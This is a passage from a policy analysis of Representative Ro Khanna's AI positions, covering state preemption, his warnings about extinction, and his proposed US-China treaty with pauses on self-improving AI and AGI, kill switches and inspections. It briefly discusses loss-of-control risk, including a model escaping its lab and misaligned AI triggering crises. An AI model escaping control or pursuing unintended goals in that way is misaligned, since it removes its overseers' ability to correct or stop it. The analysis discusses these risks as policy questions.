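3. Federal rules should be a floor, and any state should be free to go further.

Khanna's statements clearly show only that he doesn't want Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them. He could hold that view and still want either a federal floor or a federal ceiling later. The November letter doesn't show which he prefers, because Trahan also signed it and then proposed a ceiling about six months later.

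Representative Ted Lieu, another signer, has been much more explicit. He said in December 2025 that he did not oppose preemption and that a patchwork of state laws was "not ideal," but that Congress could not replace them with nothing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). He became more cautious after reading the Obernolte-Trahan draft. He said in July that a ceiling would need "a very strong federal standard" and would have to allow for how fast AI was changing. He concluded that a ceiling seemed "a little dangerous" compared with a floor, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

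Khanna defends state AI laws for two reasons, which have different implications if Congress passes a strong law. The first is that Congress will not act, so the case for state laws would weaken as soon as it did. The second is that states are good places to try out policies, which would support letting them continue, with the federal rules as a floor.

The comparison Khanna uses for his agency suggests that states couldn't set stricter rules than the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that only the federal government can regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, though it let California refuse new plants on economic grounds. Federal law also leaves states little room to set their own aircraft safety standards. An AI agency on the same model would probably take over most frontier safety rules, including much of SB 53.

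He still has a good reason to prefer a floor. A president who disliked the agency could fire its leaders or leave its jobs empty, and if state laws were gone, nobody else could step in. Under a floor, California could keep enforcing SB 53 even if the federal government did nothing. The drawback is that a company with a federal license might still have to meet California's requirements before it could sell its model there.

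No text of the Human Control Over AI Act has surfaced, so it is unclear whether it would override state laws. If the final version doesn't address this, judges will have to decide whether a federal license displaces stricter state rules, and they could well look to the nuclear cases.

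## How dangerous does he think advanced AI is, and what does he want from China?

By September 2026 Khanna thought advanced AI could end human civilization, and he wanted a binding treaty with China to prevent that. He had not talked this way in the spring. He doesn't appear to have given his own estimate of the probability, but he quoted one from an Anthropic researcher, whom he misidentified.

### From lost jobs to extinction

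In his February op-ed for Fox, Khanna wrote that he was not an AI doomer, and most of the risks he described were economic. On April 14, while promoting his billionaire tax at the National Press Club, he said again that he was not a doomer, Broadband Breakfast reported.

He was still talking mainly about jobs at the end of August. Dana Bash, host of CNN's *State of the Union* (2026), promised viewers she would ask him "how scared we all should be" of AI. In the interview he discussed children's safety online, a tax on AI and robots, a federal jobs program and data centers, but did not mention extinction, loss of control or China. Bash asked mostly about social media and data centers, so the omission alone is weak evidence. But when he complained that people did not understand AI's importance, he went straight on to jobs for young people.

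Less than two weeks later, Khanna turned to warnings from researchers at Anthropic. Common Dreams reported that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned because he no longer thought it possible to develop AI safely. Coxon said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, a colleague, backed the warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

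Khanna mistakenly wrote in his September 10 note that Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher" had resigned and given a 10% chance of extinction. Coxon resigned, but the estimate came from Hubinger, who has led a safety team at Anthropic, which may explain the mix-up. Khanna also left out that the estimate was "more than" 10% and covered a ten-year period. These errors don't make the warning less serious, and an estimate from someone who still works at the company is harder to dismiss as a grievance, though it is still one researcher's judgment rather than a measurement.

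On September 28 Khanna told CNBC that there was "actually a civilizational extinction risk," according to Stan. This doesn't contradict his denial that he is a doomer, because he was saying that extinction is possible, not predicting it. But his priorities had changed since April, when testing advanced models came last on a list of seven principles. By late September he was ready to ban self-improving AI.

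### Loss of control and misuse

Khanna said on Face the Nation on September 20, "There are two dangers to AI: either the loss of control or misuse," according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). In misuse, unlike loss of control, the system works as designed but someone uses it to do harm.

His clearest examples involve misuse. At the December shadow hearing, he warned that AI-assisted cyberattacks could "cripple our critical infrastructure," IANS reported. He also said that non-state actors could develop biological weapons, which would make every other proliferation problem "look small by comparison." He has been vaguer about loss of control. In letters to Chinese companies, he wrote that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could set off an economic, biological or nuclear crisis, but he did not explain how in the published passages.

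The two dangers need different remedies. A kill switch helps if a model stops obeying its operator, but not if the operator is the attacker. Restricting who can download a model might stop a terrorist group, but it wouldn't stop a model that escapes from the lab that built it.

Khanna also said on Face the Nation that Chinese firms had "taken no actions" on either danger. This was an overstatement, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, though signing them doesn't prove the companies kept them.

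### From model copying to a treaty

Khanna's AI work on the China committee began with Chinese theft of American AI. On April 16, two days after he spoke at the Press Club, the committee held a hearing on how China acquires it. Khanna asked whether the most significant method was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026) quotes the replies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called distillation a major issue but ranked access to computing power close to it. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator think tank, said leading AI researchers had consistently given him those two reasons for China's rapid progress. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, added that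 the US could not protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if China decided to steal them.

Khanna then asked whether the country needed AI rules and a strong agency for national security. It was a shrewd question for a Republican-led committee. Mahmood had already recommended giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. In August Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had no permanent director. In a letter released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on content manipulation by Chinese models.

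In September, Khanna asked the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American labs in a commitment to "pace the frontier," meaning to slow down until safeguards caught up. None replied by his September 22 deadline, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

The next day, with Trump about to host Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, Khanna led a virtual hearing on a binding US-China agreement. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, testified that good governance does not slow innovation and cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises (Revell, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*, 2026). All eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump the same day to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).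 Seventeen Democratic senators went further and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

The two governments were discussing something much smaller. *US pitches new AI alert system to China* (Viviani, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. After the meeting, China said Xi had told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Neither idea would slow AI development. But Bessent's proposal has a good precedent, since the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, a year before they first limited their nuclear arms.

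On September 29 Khanna wrote to the three Chinese companies again. He asked about five things:

- whether they were developing RSI, and how humans would keep control of it
- their plans and timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that exceeds human capabilities, and for superintelligence
- whether they were building kill switches
- how they tested models before release, and whether they did so on computers cut off from outside networks
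- whether they would help develop ways to verify a treaty and let independent inspectors in

He also accused them of human rights abuses, censorship, helping China's military and illicitly distilling American models. These accusations were unlikely to win their cooperation, and he may not have expected it. He told them that each refusal would "strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty." That inference is shaky because a Chinese company could hardly accept foreign inspectors without Beijing's approval, so its silence might equally mean that Beijing would reject a treaty.

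In a separate and more useful letter, Khanna asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for two assessments, one of how well the US could respond if people lost control of an advanced system and one of how well Xi and the Communist Party understood the catastrophic risks. A treaty depends heavily on Xi's understanding of those risks, because he has little reason to give up something valuable to prevent a disaster he doesn't believe could happen.

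Around the start of October, Khanna returned to domestic matters with the attack on tech billionaires that Bolt answered. The rest of that month's announcements from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP mostly covered other subjects, such as a stock brokerage's links to China and Khanna's tour of the South.

### The five treaty terms

Khanna returned to the treaty at the December shadow hearing. He restated five terms that he had set out at the previous one, apparently the September 23 session:

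1. A global pause on RSI.
2. A global pause on AGI.
3. Mandatory kill switches.
4. Mandatory audits.
5. Robust verification that Beijing is complying.

The pause on AGI is the hardest to define. If exceeding humans at one task is enough, some models have already done it, but if a model has to exceed them at everything, the pause might begin too late to help. Khanna also hasn't explained what would end either pause. A federal agency could lift his domestic ban, but no international agency has that role.

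He described verification as a check on Beijing, but China would insist on checking American labs too. That would mean letting Chinese-approved inspectors into companies that, according to Mahmood, already cannot keep their model weights safe from China.

### A smaller request

Khanna conceded in December that "a comprehensive treaty will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in office, but said the world could not wait two years for one. He named three areas where the two governments could act quickly, beginning with what he called saving the internet.

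Khanna said that AI was finding software flaws at an unprecedented rate and that websites were going down almost daily. He cited a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an AI botnet, a network of hijacked computers, might be only six months from collapsing the internet. Khanna wants Beijing to regulate China's freely downloadable models, which have weaker safeguards, before that happens. He argued that this is in China's own interest, because a crash of critical infrastructure could cause a global recession that would hurt China as much as the US.

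This is a better opening request than a pause on AGI because Xi can worry about hospitals and banks going offline without believing in superintelligence. China would still have to give something up, because Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. New rules also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

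### If losing is a nightmare, why not win?

Khanna told the December hearing that losing the AI race to China would be "an economic and national security nightmare" and would make Chinese surveillance the global norm. Yet in September he had said that "winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," which he called catastrophic for civilization.

The two statements are consistent if he means different contests. He wants American companies to win the competition over whose models the world uses, but he doesn't want anyone to win the rush to build self-improving or superhuman AI, because whoever built it first might not be able to control it. In December he called this "competing with common sense."

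The nuclear comparison partly supports him, since the US and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals while they remained rivals. But a country can build a missile and never launch it, whereas AI is valuable because people use it. There is also no clear line between ordinary work on coding models and recursive self-improvement (RSI), so Khanna cannot entirely separate the two contests.

He said attackers were already using Chinese open-weight models, and called that "a strong case for making sure we stay ahead." An American lead could help defenders find and fix flaws first, but it would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. His request that Beijing regulate those models is therefore a better response than staying ahead.

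### Could anyone verify a pause?

Nobody can yet fully verify an AI agreement with China, and Khanna's plans reflect that. He has proposed joint working groups of American and Chinese scientists to develop verification technology, and he wants US intelligence agencies to learn to monitor China's frontier labs.

Some of the inspection work looks feasible, because chips and the electricity they use are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips, read power meters and compare a data center's records with its equipment. They could also watch a lab test its kill switch. Similar inspections worked for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched whole classes of weapons being destroyed.

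A pause on RSI is harder to check because it bans a kind of research. A lab could test ways for a model to improve itself in small experiments, on the same computers it uses for permitted work, and an inspector might see nothing unusual. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program, partly in laboratories that appeared civilian.

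A workable treaty would therefore probably limit the computing power that anyone could use for training, because inspectors can measure that. This limit would be cruder than the rule Khanna wants, because it would block some harmless projects and allow dangerous ones that needed little computing power. Negotiators would also have to lower it as training became more efficient.

### Restraint while China competes

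The most common objection is that China would keep developing advanced AI. That is also why some worried researchers stay at the labs. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said AI developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less careful rivals, according to Common Dreams. Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat and Khanna ally, raised a similar concern in April. He asked whether China would take the same precautions as Anthropic, which had held back its Mythos model because hackers could use it to find flaws in critical systems. Alperovitch replied that China already requires researchers to report such flaws to the government before making them public.

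Khanna answers that both countries would stop together, which works for the treaty but not for his domestic bill. The bill calls for the administration to seek enforceable agreements and to use targeted export controls to deter China from building dangerous AI. But Stan's account mentions no requirement that China agree before the ban on self-improving AI takes effect, so American labs could be under the ban for years while Chinese labs were not.

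The testimony from April gives him a partial defense. If Chinese labs advance by copying American models and using American chips, faster American progress also speeds up China, so the American lead is worth less than it seems. An American pause would leave Chinese labs with less to copy, but they also do original research, so the pause would slow them without stopping them.

Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion. In September its foreign ministry attacked Amodei for asking the US to curb China's AI while arguing for a global slowdown, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Khanna supports both a treaty and export controls, which invites the same response. If a pause began while American models were ahead and the chip controls were still in place, China could see it as a way to make that lead permanent. Khanna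 could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but he does not appear to have proposed this.

*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues more modestly that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. Khanna's December request is close to that view. His treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans. There is some Republican interest. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania called in November for Congress to work toward a global solution, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026), but he sits in the House, which doesn't vote on treaties.
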